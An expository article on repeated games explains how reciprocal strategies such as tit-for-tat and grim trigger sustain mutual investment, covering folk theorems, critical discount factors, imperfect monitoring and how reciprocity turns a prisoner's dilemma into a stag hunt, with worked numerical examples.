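# Cooperation spirals in repeated games: when reciprocal strategies sustain mutual investment

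## Repeated games, reciprocal strategies and mutual investment

In a repeated game, the same players interact many times, knowing what happened in earlier rounds. Game theorists use repeated games to study why people, animals, firms and states make sacrifices to help one another when nobody forces them to. Two neighbouring farmers who lend each other machinery are in such a game. Each loan helps the borrower more than it burdens the lender, so both benefit if both lend, but each would do better still by borrowing and never lending. The arrangement may last because each farmer can make next month's loan depend on this month's. A cooperation spiral is a run of rounds in which each player's increase prompts an increase by the other. The process can also run downwards, with each player's cut prompting a cut by the other.

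### One round of the donation game

The usual model of the farmers' temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with the dilemma's payoffs a hundred times, so it was a repeated game almost from the start. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the story, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent.

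The donation game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma with simpler arithmetic. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, describe it as the most basic model of reciprocity. Two players choose at the same moment. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, where b is greater than c. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann earns the following when she plays Ben.

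| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2 (b − c) | −1 (−c) |
| Ann defects | 3 (b) | 0 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. So she defects either way. Ben's payoffs mirror hers, so he defects too, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

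Defecting gains Ann 1 in either column. LaPorte and colleagues call this property "equal gains from switching". Many prisoner's dilemmas lack it. With the other commonly used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. With equal gains from switching, if all rounds count equally, a player's total depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on when. Taking turns at giving brings each player an average of 1 a round, half of what steady mutual cooperation brings.

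### What changes when the players expect to meet again

When Ann and Ben expect to play another round together, Ben can base his next choice on Ann's last one, so a strategy becomes a rule for how to play throughout their relationship. The single round they repeat is called the stage game.

How much this helps depends on how much future payoffs count. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's, and it includes the chance that there is a next round. If Ann is perfectly patient but the relationship has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round, δ is 0.9. A payoff of 2 in every round is then worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ), or 20.

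It matters whether the players know when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperation in round 99 then can't be rewarded in round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) therefore bases the case for reciprocity on players who do not know when the game will end. The prospect of future rounds then gives them a reason to cooperate, which he calls the shadow of the future.

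Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Ann's last move. If Ann always cooperates, she collects 2/(1 − δ). If she always defects, she collects 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. She could also alternate between defecting and cooperating to earn 3, −1, 3, −1, but this is no better than always cooperating once δ reaches 1/3. Axelrod gives the general theorem for the prisoner's dilemma, and in the donation game his condition reduces to δ ≥ c/b. When it holds, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself, so two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

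It is also an equilibrium at every δ for both players to always defect, because giving to someone who never gives back is a pure loss. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The folk theorems describe the wide range of average payoffs that patient players can sustain.

### The strategies with names

A player using a reciprocal strategy gives more after their partner has given more, and less after their partner has given less. Tit-for-tat is the simplest example. The table compares it with four other standard rules, showing how likely a player using each rule is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round.

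| Strategy | Rule | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Never cooperate. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Play tit-for-tat, but answer a defection with cooperation with some probability g. | 1 | g | 1 | g |
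| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move after a payoff of 3 or 2, and switch after 0 or −1. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the partner's first defection, then defect for ever. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The response slope, r, measures reciprocity as the increase in a player's next investment, or chance of cooperating, when the partner's last one rises by one unit. It is 0 for always-defect, 1 for tit-for-tat, and 1 − g for generous tit-for-tat. For win-stay, lose-shift, it is 1 if the player has just cooperated and −1 if the player has just defected. A player who has just defected therefore goes on exploiting a partner who keeps cooperating, so the strategy is reciprocal only in a loose sense.

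Players with the same slope can also differ in generosity. In the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity*, one player cooperates with probability 0.9 after the other cooperates and 0.3 after the other defects, while the second player uses 0.7 and 0.1. Both slopes are 0.6. In the long run, the first player cooperates in 9/16 of rounds and the second in 7/16. With b = 3 and c = 1, the more generous player earns 0.75 a round and the less generous one earns 1.25.

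### Where the idea of reciprocity came from

In biology the idea goes back to Robert Trivers, who argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) that natural selection can favour costly help to an unrelated individual if the help tends to be returned later and helpers stop helping those who don't return it. Axelrod recalls in *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992) that he was worried about nuclear war, and that reading about computer chess tournaments gave him the idea of inviting experts to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program entered, and it won both that tournament and a second one with 62 entries. Axelrod then worked out mathematically how a small cluster of reciprocators could gain a foothold among egoists, and brought in the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton to develop the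 biological side. Their article, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, appeared in *Science* in 1981.

Grim trigger did badly in the same tournaments, placing 7th of 14 in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, where Axelrod reports that it came last among the 39 "nice" strategies, the ones that never defect first. Many opponents defected occasionally to see what they could get away with. Grim trigger could not announce its threat beforehand, so they learned of it only after they had triggered it, and both sides then defected for most of the remaining rounds.

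A strategy's tournament ranking is evidence of how it performs against a particular set of opponents, so tit-for-tat's victories may not generalise. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran longer evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection, and win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well. *Direct Reciprocity* reports that Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) examined 45,600 tournaments and found that Axelrod's rules of thumb for successful play do not hold up across different sets of opponents. In a demonstration in that chapter with just five entrants, always-defect finishes first and tit-for-tat third.

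### Investment by degrees

Most real help varies in amount, which a simple choice between cooperating and defecting does not capture. For example, a farmer can lend a tractor for a day or a week. In the graded version of the game, a player invests an amount x at cost C(x), and the partner receives a benefit B(x). If Ann invests x and Ben invests y, Ann's payoff is B(y) − C(x). Her investment does not affect B(y) in the same round, so if they play only once, her best investment is still zero.

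In the simplest case, B(x) = 3x and C(x) = x, where investing 1 is cooperation in the donation game and investing 0 is defection. Each additional unit costs 1 and yields 3, so the pair does best by investing as much as they can. In practice, each additional unit usually yields less than the one before. If B(x) = 3√x and C(x) = x, an investment of 1 still yields 3 at a cost of 1, but when both players invest equally, each player's payoff peaks at x = 2.25, where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. Beyond that point, raising their investments together lowers both payoffs, which fall to zero at x = 9.

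Suppose both players in the linear case follow a reciprocal rule with a response slope of 1, so each changes their investment by as much as the partner changed theirs in the previous round. In the upward run, Ann and Ben have each been investing 2 and earning 4 a round when Ann raises her investment by 1. In the downward run, they have each been investing 4 and earning 8 a round when Ann cuts hers by 1. Each pair of numbers lists Ann first, then Ben.

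| Round | Upward: investments | Upward: payoffs | Downward: investments | Downward: payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 7 | 3, 4 | 9, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 5, 9 | 2, 3 | 7, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both runs follow the same rule and differ only in the direction of the first change. The incentives in round 1 favor cutting, because Ann loses 1 by being first to raise and gains 1 by being first to cut. The benefit of raising and the harm from cutting come in later rounds. If Ben matches her raise and both then keep their investments steady, she earns 2 more than before in every later round. This makes up for her initial loss when 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3, which is also the threshold for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation, but she has to believe that Ben will match her raise.

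### Strategic complements and substitutes

Economists call two players' choices strategic complements if a higher choice by one raises the other's gain from choosing higher too, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. The terms come from the study of competing firms. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, used them to work out when an aggressive move in one market helps or hurts a firm in another. *Strategic complementarity in games*, by Vives and Vravosinos (2024), gives the condition for smooth payoffs. If Ann's payoff is u(x, y), the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is at least zero everywhere for complements and at most zero everywhere for substitutes.

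Prices are the classic complement because a firm usually gains more from raising its own price when a rival charges more. Vives and Vravosinos report that Amiti and colleagues (2019) found strong effects of this kind among large Belgian manufacturers and none among small ones. Output in a two-firm market is the classic substitute because a firm does best to produce less when its rival produces more.

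A game of strategic complements can have several equilibria, with a highest and a lowest among them. If each player also benefits when the other chooses higher, as with investment, the highest equilibrium is the best of them for everyone and the lowest is the worst. When players keep adjusting to one another's last choice, they climb to an equilibrium if their best replies are above their current choices, and fall to one if their best replies are below. Where they finish can therefore depend on where they started. With strategic substitutes, an increase by Ann gives Ben a reason to cut his own investment.

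The donation game is on the boundary between the two. Ann's payoff B(y) − C(x) has a cross-derivative of exactly zero, so Ben's generosity by itself doesn't change how much Ann gains or loses by being more generous. Equal gains from switching expresses the same fact when players can only cooperate or defect. Any complementarity has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a different stage game, such as a joint project where one partner's effort makes the other's more productive, or from the way players condition future rounds on past ones.

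Complementarity also differs from a response slope. The slope describes how a player responds after the partner gives more, whereas complementarity concerns which response would benefit the player. Someone may match a partner's gifts out of habit or a sense of fairness even when doing so gains them nothing.

### Lasting, starting and surviving mistakes

It helps to ask separately whether high mutual investment can last, whether it will start, and whether it survives mistakes. It can be stable once established yet never begin, or it can begin easily and collapse at the first misunderstanding.

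Whether cooperation lasts depends on whether it is an equilibrium. As Axelrod notes, grim trigger can sustain cooperation under the least favourable conditions in which any strategy can. In the donation game, tit-for-tat requires no more patience than grim trigger, and a discount factor of δ = 1/3 is enough for either.

Getting started is harder, because a lone reciprocator among defectors gives once, loses 1 and then stops. When δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gains 20 from a relationship with another reciprocator and loses 1 in a relationship with a defector. If a few tit-for-tat players join a large population of defectors who earn practically nothing from one another, they earn more than the defectors once about one in twenty of their relationships is with another reciprocator. Players can also limit the loss by starting with a small investment and increasing it when the partner matches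 it, as in the raise-the-stakes strategy.

Reciprocal strategies also differ in how they respond to mistakes. If Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and are each earning 2 a round when Ann defects by accident, Ben defects in the next round while Ann returns to cooperating. Ann then retaliates, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each averages 1 a round until another accident changes the pattern. After the same mistake, two grim-trigger players drop to 0 a round and stay there.

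## What folk theorems guarantee and how much investment they allow

Folk theorems address whether high mutual investment can last once it exists. Each theorem identifies a range of average payoffs, any of which sufficiently patient players can earn in some equilibrium of the repeated game. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone had published it.

### Friedman's theorem and a stronger one

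Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that an equilibrium of the repeated game can give players any achievable average payoffs that are better for every one of them than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, such as mutual defection. This holds if the game has no known last round, everyone sees what the others have done, and the players discount the future little enough.

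To support such an outcome, the players follow a plan that produces the desired average payoffs until somebody departs from it, and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. Departing brings a limited immediate gain but a loss in every later round. As δ approaches 1, the total value of those losses grows without limit, so it outweighs the gain if the players are patient enough.

The threat is also credible, because no player can gain by abandoning a stage-game equilibrium alone. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect, meaning that they form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that never occur if everyone follows the strategies. Friedman considered only Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that his strategies meet the stricter standard.

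Fudenberg and Maskin also extended the guarantee to lower payoffs. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible, so no equilibrium can give anyone less. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a two-player game with finitely many actions, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff is the average outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1. The theorem assumes that players can coordinate on a public random event such as a coin toss. Without one, they can come close to the same averages by alternating between outcomes.

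Holding a player to the minimax payoff may hurt the punisher, who then needs a reason to carry out the punishment. In earlier proofs for perfectly patient players, a punisher who refused would be punished in turn, as would anyone who refused to carry out that punishment, and so on. With discounting this can fail, since each punishment may have to be harsher than the last, and adding distant rounds makes a punishment only slightly harsher. Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this problem by having both players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the original plan. A deviation during the punishment restarts it. The punishment has to be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that completing it and returning to the plan is better than receiving the minimax payoff for ever.

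With three or more players, the theorem also requires feasible payoffs to vary enough for the group to reward each punisher separately. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, but every subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff of at least 1/4, because the group cannot reward punishers without also rewarding the offender.

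In the donation game, Ben can hold Ann to a payoff of 0 by always defecting, the same payoff she gets from mutual defection. The two theorems therefore cover the same payoffs, including very unequal ones. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ben could cooperate in every round while Ann cooperates in only 40% of them. Ann would average 2.6 a round and Ben 0.2. If both are patient enough, this is an equilibrium, because Ben would average 0 a round once cooperation ended.

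### The critical discount factor

Grim trigger sustains steady mutual cooperation at the same threshold as tit-for-tat. Ann can earn b − c in every round by cooperating, or b once and 0 afterwards by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a one-in-three chance of another round is therefore enough to sustain cooperation if the players don't discount future payoffs for any other reason. The relationship then lasts only one and a half rounds on average.

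No strategy requires less patience than grim trigger, because Ben cannot punish Ann more harshly than by giving her nothing forever. The change at the threshold is abrupt. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, but there are many others when δ is exactly 1/2.

*Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Mermer, Müller and Suetens, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a stage game with many possible choices. The critical discount factor is the one-round gain from defecting, divided by the difference between the defector's payoff and the payoff in the stage-game equilibrium. In the donation game, this is again c/b.

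Mermer and colleagues point out that the formula omits the "sucker" payoff, which a cooperator receives when the partner defects. They compare it with a stricter threshold from Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, who wanted to predict when players will actually cooperate as well as when they could. In the donation game the stricter threshold is 2c/(b + c), or 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. For δ between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but the risk of cooperating alone is a reason not to cooperate.

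### The largest investment that can last

The grim-trigger calculation carries over to graded investment. Suppose Ann and Ben each invest x in every round, and both stop for ever if either invests less. If Ann is going to cut at all, she should cut to zero, since a small cut brings the same punishment as a large one. She then receives B(x) once and nothing later. Assuming that zero investment costs nothing and yields nothing, the common level x can last when

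(B(x) − C(x))/(1 − δ) ≥ B(x), which simplifies to δB(x) ≥ C(x).

Ann's investment today must cost her no more than the discounted benefit she receives tomorrow. Kamihigashi and Furusawa (2007), in *Global Dynamics in Infinitely Repeated Games with Additively Separable Continuous Payoffs*, reach the same condition for players who respond only to each other's last action. They also allow unequal investments. If Ann invests x and Ben y, the arrangement can last when δB(y) ≥ C(x) and δB(x) ≥ C(y).

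In the linear case, with B(x) = 3x and C(x) = x, the required δ doesn't depend on the amount invested. The players can sustain any level of investment if δ is at least 1/3, and none otherwise.

Now suppose returns diminish, with benefit B(x) = 4√x and cost C(x) = x. The efficient investment is x = 4, where the marginal benefit, 2/√x, equals the marginal cost, 1. Each player then earns 4 a round. Players can sustain an investment of x if 4δ√x ≥ x, or x ≤ 16δ², so they can sustain the efficient level only if δ ≥ 1/2.

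| δ | Largest level that can last | Best level that can last | Payoff per round at the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 12.96 | 4 | 4 |

Even very impatient players can sustain a little investment here, because a small investment yields much more than the amount invested. At δ = 0.25, they invest a quarter of the efficient amount and still earn three quarters of the efficient payoff. Patient players can also sustain too much investment. At δ = 0.9, they could keep investing 12.96 each while earning only 1.44 a round, because stopping would leave them with nothing.

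More productive investment doesn't necessarily make efficiency easier to reach. If the benefit doubles to 8√x, the efficient level rises to 16 and the largest sustainable level rises to 64δ², so efficiency still requires δ ≥ 1/2.

### Why tit-for-tat's punishment is not credible

Mutual tit-for-tat is also a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ c/b. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, each time Ann cooperates she pays c now and receives b in the next round. This is worth δb − c to her regardless of earlier moves, and it has no further effect because Ben looks back only one round. The textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* checks separately whether a player gains by defecting for ever, once, or for several rounds. In the donation game, all three answers depend on the sign of δb − c. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that versions of tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat with longer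 memories are also Nash equilibria.

The same calculation shows why the punishment is not credible. When δ is above c/b, Ann gains by cooperating in every round, including the round after Ben defects, when tit-for-tat requires her to defect. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, she gets about 11 if she retaliates, because the two then take turns defecting. If she cooperates instead, both players return to cooperation and she gets 20. When δ is below c/b, she would rather defect in every round. She is willing both to reward and to punish only when δ equals c/b.

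Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that in any prisoner's dilemma, mutual tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only if two equations linking the payoffs and the discount factor both hold. In the donation game, both equations reduce to δ = c/b. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discount factor satisfies both, so mutual tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect.

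Kalai and colleagues also proved a broader result. Suppose neither player randomises and at least one ignores their own past moves. Then the only pair of strategies that remains subgame perfect over a range of discount factors, however narrow, is permanent defection by both. How much this matters depends on whether anyone ever departs from the plan. If Ann and Ben never make mistakes, neither has to carry out the threat, so the Nash equilibrium is enough.

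### Strategies that make punishment worthwhile

Grim trigger is subgame perfect if a player's own defection also sets it off. Suppose Ann reacts only to Ben's defections, and she defects by accident. In the next round she would cooperate while Ben begins to punish her, so she would lose 1 and gain nothing in return. If both players instead defect from then on, each is playing a best response to the other.

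Fudenberg and Maskin's temporary punishments let players return to cooperation after a defection. In the donation game, the shortest version is essentially win-stay, lose-shift, where after one player defects, both defect for one round and then resume cooperation. A defector gains c at once and loses b − c in the next round, so the punishment deters defection when δ ≥ c/(b − c). Shorter punishments require more patience. With b = 3 and c = 1, a one-round punishment requires δ ≥ 1/2, two rounds require about 0.37, and the requirement approaches 1/3 as the punishment grows longer.

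Another approach is to let the offender make amends. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* describes a variant of tit-for-tat that Sugden calls T1 and Myerson calls "getting even". A player who defects without justification loses good standing and regains it by cooperating. If Ann defects by accident, she then cooperates while Ben defects once. She accepts his defection as justified, and both return to cooperating. Ann loses 1 in the round when she makes amends, but delaying would also delay her return to earning 2 a round. When δ ≥ c/b, she prefers to make amends at once, so this repair needs no more patience than grim trigger. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) also shows that a modified tit-for-tat can be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

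Making amends depends on both players agreeing about who is at fault. Contrite tit-for-tat, which tracks standing, recovers well when players make the wrong move by accident, according to *The logic of contrition*. It is vulnerable when a player misperceives the partner's move.

Players can also forgive some defections. If Ann's cooperation raises Ben's chance of cooperating in the next round by r (his response slope), she gains δbr − c by cooperating, which is zero when r = c/(δb). With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this slope is about 0.37, and Ben can achieve it with generous tit-for-tat by forgiving 63% of defections. Ann then does equally well by cooperating or defecting after any history, so she has no reason to depart from the strategy.

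Kamihigashi and Furusawa apply this principle to graded actions. When Ann cuts her investment, Ben cuts his just enough that her discounted loss equals what she saved. Such responses can support every steady investment level x that satisfies δB(x) ≥ C(x), and they punish a small cut less severely than a large one.

They don't always restore the old level, though. Suppose B(x) = 4√x and C(x) = x again, with δ = 0.8 and both players investing 4. If Ann cuts to 3, Ben has to reply with about 2.85 to cancel her saving. Ann then replies with 2.69, and successive replies fall towards 1.44. Both players are following equilibrium strategies in this downward spiral. Kamihigashi and Furusawa find the same pattern in some equilibria of a game between two firms, where a small price cut leads to a price war that starts slowly and then accelerates.

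### When players cannot see each other's moves clearly

So far each player has known exactly what the other did. Under imperfect monitoring, each sees only a signal of the other's action. The signal is public if both see the same one and private if each sees a different one.

Public signals still let the players agree on when to punish, but they will sometimes punish when nobody has defected. Suppose Ann and Ben see a shared report after each round. It is bad 10% of the time when both have cooperated and 90% of the time when one of them has defected, and they stop cooperating permanently after the first bad report. With b = 3 and c = 1, the critical discount factor rises from 1/3 to 0.4. At δ = 0.9 they are still willing to cooperate, but each player's expected discounted payoff at the start falls from 20 to about 10.5. A shorter punishment would recover some of the difference. Very patient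 players can still reach nearly all the payoffs in the folk theorem if the signals are informative enough to distinguish one player's deviations from the other's.

Private signals remove that common ground. If Ann believes Ben is cooperating, she should treat a bad signal as an error, and punishing him may cause cooperation to break down. If she punishes him, Ben can't tell whether she is retaliating or cheating. But if neither ever acts on a bad signal, both can defect without being punished.

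One solution is to make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, as with the softened responses above. Ann then doesn't need to know what Ben has seen. If each player's signal is right with probability p, Ann's cooperation raises the chance that Ben sees a good signal by 2p − 1. To keep her indifferent, Ben's chance of cooperating must be c/(δb(2p − 1)) higher after a good signal than after a bad one. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, this difference is about 0.46. If both players always cooperate after a good signal and 54% of the time after a bad one, each cooperates in about 93% of rounds.

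The 0.46 has to be exact, because if the signals become slightly more accurate, Ann strictly prefers to cooperate and no longer has a reason to carry out her punishments. Compte and Postlewaite (2010) object in *Plausible Cooperation* that equilibria in games with private signals typically rely on such fine-tuning. Small changes in the payoffs or signals can destroy these equilibria, and a change in the order in which people act may do so too.

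They also doubt that people could find such strategies. A player would need to know how the partner's signals depend on the player's own actions, but the player never observes those signals. The number of possible strategies would also make trial and error hard. In their example, two spouses take turns cooking, and each night the cook either makes an effort or shirks. After a month there are about a billion possible histories, and a complete strategy specifies what to do after each one.

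Compte and Postlewaite propose a simpler account, in which a player is either normal and cooperates, or upset and defects. A bad signal can make a normal player upset. If nothing reversed this, errors would eventually leave both players upset for good. In their main model, an occasional public signal returns both to normal. Without such a signal, one player can lead and the other follow, or both can let a good signal repair the relationship more than a bad one damages it.

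This makes cooperation less sensitive to exact payoffs and probabilities, but the model achieves that partly by limiting players' choices. Players decide how to act when upset but can't control what upsets them. Compte and Postlewaite (2007) present an earlier version of the model in *Repeated Relationships with Limits on Information Processing*. They acknowledge that their notion of equilibrium is weaker than the usual one because it considers only deviations within this small set of strategies.

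### What the theorems leave open

Even when cooperation is possible, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and the folk theorems don't determine which equilibrium will arise. Compte and Postlewaite also leave this question open in their own model. Rasmusen (1992) shows that subgame perfection rules out almost no behavior that an observer could see over a limited number of rounds. Even if Ann and Ben behaved erratically for a hundred rounds, the rounds that followed could have given them reason to do so, if they were patient enough.

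A known last round doesn't necessarily narrow the possibilities either. It does narrow them if each player is certain that the other is rational and has the usual payoffs. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of facing a player with different motives can support almost any payoffs above the minimax level if the game is long enough. The payoffs it supports depend on what those motives might be.

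The theorems also give no reason for investment to climb gradually. Yet Kamihigashi and Furusawa find equilibria in which cooperation grows step by step. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, for example, two players can each set their chance of cooperating at 1/3 plus 2/3 of their partner's previous chance. If both start at 0, the chance rises to 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70, and approaches 1. Under the same rule, players who both start at 1 stay there and earn more from the first round.

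## How reciprocal strategies create strategic complementarity

In a repeated donation game with patient players, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so Ann's best choice can depend on what she expects Ben to do. In a single round, her best choice does not depend on Ben. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 whatever he does, so the complementarity (her gain from cooperating when he cooperates minus her gain from cooperating when he defects) is zero.

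Repeating the game does not by itself create complementarity. Suppose Ann and Ben each commit at the start to cooperate in every round or to defect in every round, with δ = 0.8. Cooperating then lowers Ann's payoff over the whole relationship by 1/(1 − δ) = 5 whatever Ben does, so the complementarity is still zero.

### From a fixed cost to a conditional gain

Now let the two players choose between tit-for-tat and always-defect for the whole game. Ann's discounted totals are as follows.

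| | Ben plays tit-for-tat | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays tit-for-tat | 10 | −1 |
| Ann always defects | 3 | 0 |

If Ben reciprocates, Ann gains 7 by reciprocating too. If he always defects, reciprocating loses her 1. The complementarity is now 8, and in general it is

[(b − c)/(1 − δ) − b] − (−c) = δ(b − c)/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the discounted value of mutual cooperation from the second round onwards. The first round adds nothing because neither player has a previous move to respond to, so the whole complementarity of 8 comes from the conditional response. If the reciprocators play generous tit-for-tat instead, the term becomes rδ(b − c)/(1 − δ), where r is their response slope, so a weaker response creates proportionally less complementarity. For example, forgiving a quarter of defections gives r = 0.75 and a complementarity of 6.

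Ann profits from cooperating with Ben if he reciprocates, and reciprocating herself limits her loss if he turns out to be a defector. If she cooperated unconditionally, she would still gain 7 with a tit-for-tat partner, but she would lose 5 instead of 1 with a defector.

### The dilemma becomes a stag hunt

Game theorists call a game with this pattern of payoffs a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. In the version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Each does best to hunt whatever the other is hunting, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes. Nobody gains by switching to hare when their partner hunts stag, so the only reason to hunt hare is doubt about what the partner will do.

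Skyrms transforms a prisoner's dilemma in the same way, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round. Two players who cooperate until the other defects earn 7.5 each. If one of them meets a defector, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator earns 4. Two defectors earn 5 each. The single round is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus a fixed 2 for each player, so the players' responses again create all the complementarity, which is 1.5 here. Skyrms concludes that the shadow of the future turns the problem of cooperation into the stag hunters' problem of trust, rather than solving it.

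*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives separate formulas for the temptation to exploit a cooperator and the loss a cooperator suffers against a defector, each relative to the gain from mutual cooperation. In one round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, both equal 0.5. With tit-for-tat and δ = 0.8, the temptation disappears, falling to −0.7, but the loss falls only to 0.1. Raising δ further shrinks the loss but never eliminates it, so always-defect remains an equilibrium.

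### How many reciprocators are enough

Suppose Ann draws her partner at random from a population in which a share p plays tit-for-tat and everyone else always defects. At δ = 0.8, reciprocating gains her 7 with probability p and loses her 1 otherwise. Her expected gain is 7p − (1 − p), or 8p − 1, which is positive once p exceeds 1/8. In general the tipping share is the loss from meeting a defector divided by the complementarity:

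p* = c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

| δ | Complementarity | Tipping share of reciprocators |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 3/4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1/18 |

Ann has to be certain that her partner reciprocates for cooperation to be worthwhile when the discount factor δ is 1/3, the lowest value at which cooperation is an equilibrium, but when δ is 0.9, it is enough that a small minority of potential partners reciprocate.

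The tipping share is one source of self-reinforcing cooperation. If people tend to switch to whichever strategy earns more, each new reciprocator above the tipping share makes reciprocating more attractive to everyone else. At δ = 0.8, the gain from reciprocating is 0.6 when 20% of the population does it and 3 when half does. Below the tipping share of 1/8, the same feedback drives reciprocators out. This can happen without a cooperation spiral inside any one relationship, because the number of reciprocators changes while each pair of them cooperates from the start.

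The share p can also be the probability Ann assigns to a single partner being a reciprocator. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) uses p this way and defines the basin of attraction of always-defect as the range of beliefs, from 0 up to p*, at which defecting earns more than grim trigger. Grim trigger has the same tipping share as tit-for-tat here because it earns as much as tit-for-tat against both reciprocators and defectors.

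With graded investment, the tipping share depends on how much the reciprocators invest. If B(x) = 4√x, C(x) = x and δ = 0.8, the tipping share is one partner in four when reciprocators invest at the efficient level of 4, but only one in twelve when they invest 1. The share is lower at 1 because the smaller investment returns more per unit.

### What moves the tipping point

As players become more patient, the tipping share falls towards zero. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) credits Myerson with proving this for always-defect against grim trigger when nobody makes mistakes. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a larger set of strategies, which spread when they earn more than average. It finds that the fraction of starting populations that end in defection shrinks to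 zero as players become more patient and the horizon lengthens.

A tipping share calculated for two strategies may not hold when others are present, though. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* also proves that grim trigger has a rival against which its basin of attraction becomes arbitrarily small if players are patient enough and mistakes are rare enough. Even unconditional cooperators can raise the tipping share. At δ = 0.8, a defector earns 15 over a relationship with an unconditional cooperator, while a reciprocator earns only 10. If 20% of the population cooperates unconditionally, reciprocators must make up 22.5% of the population before reciprocating beats defecting, compared with 12.5% when there are no unconditional cooperators.

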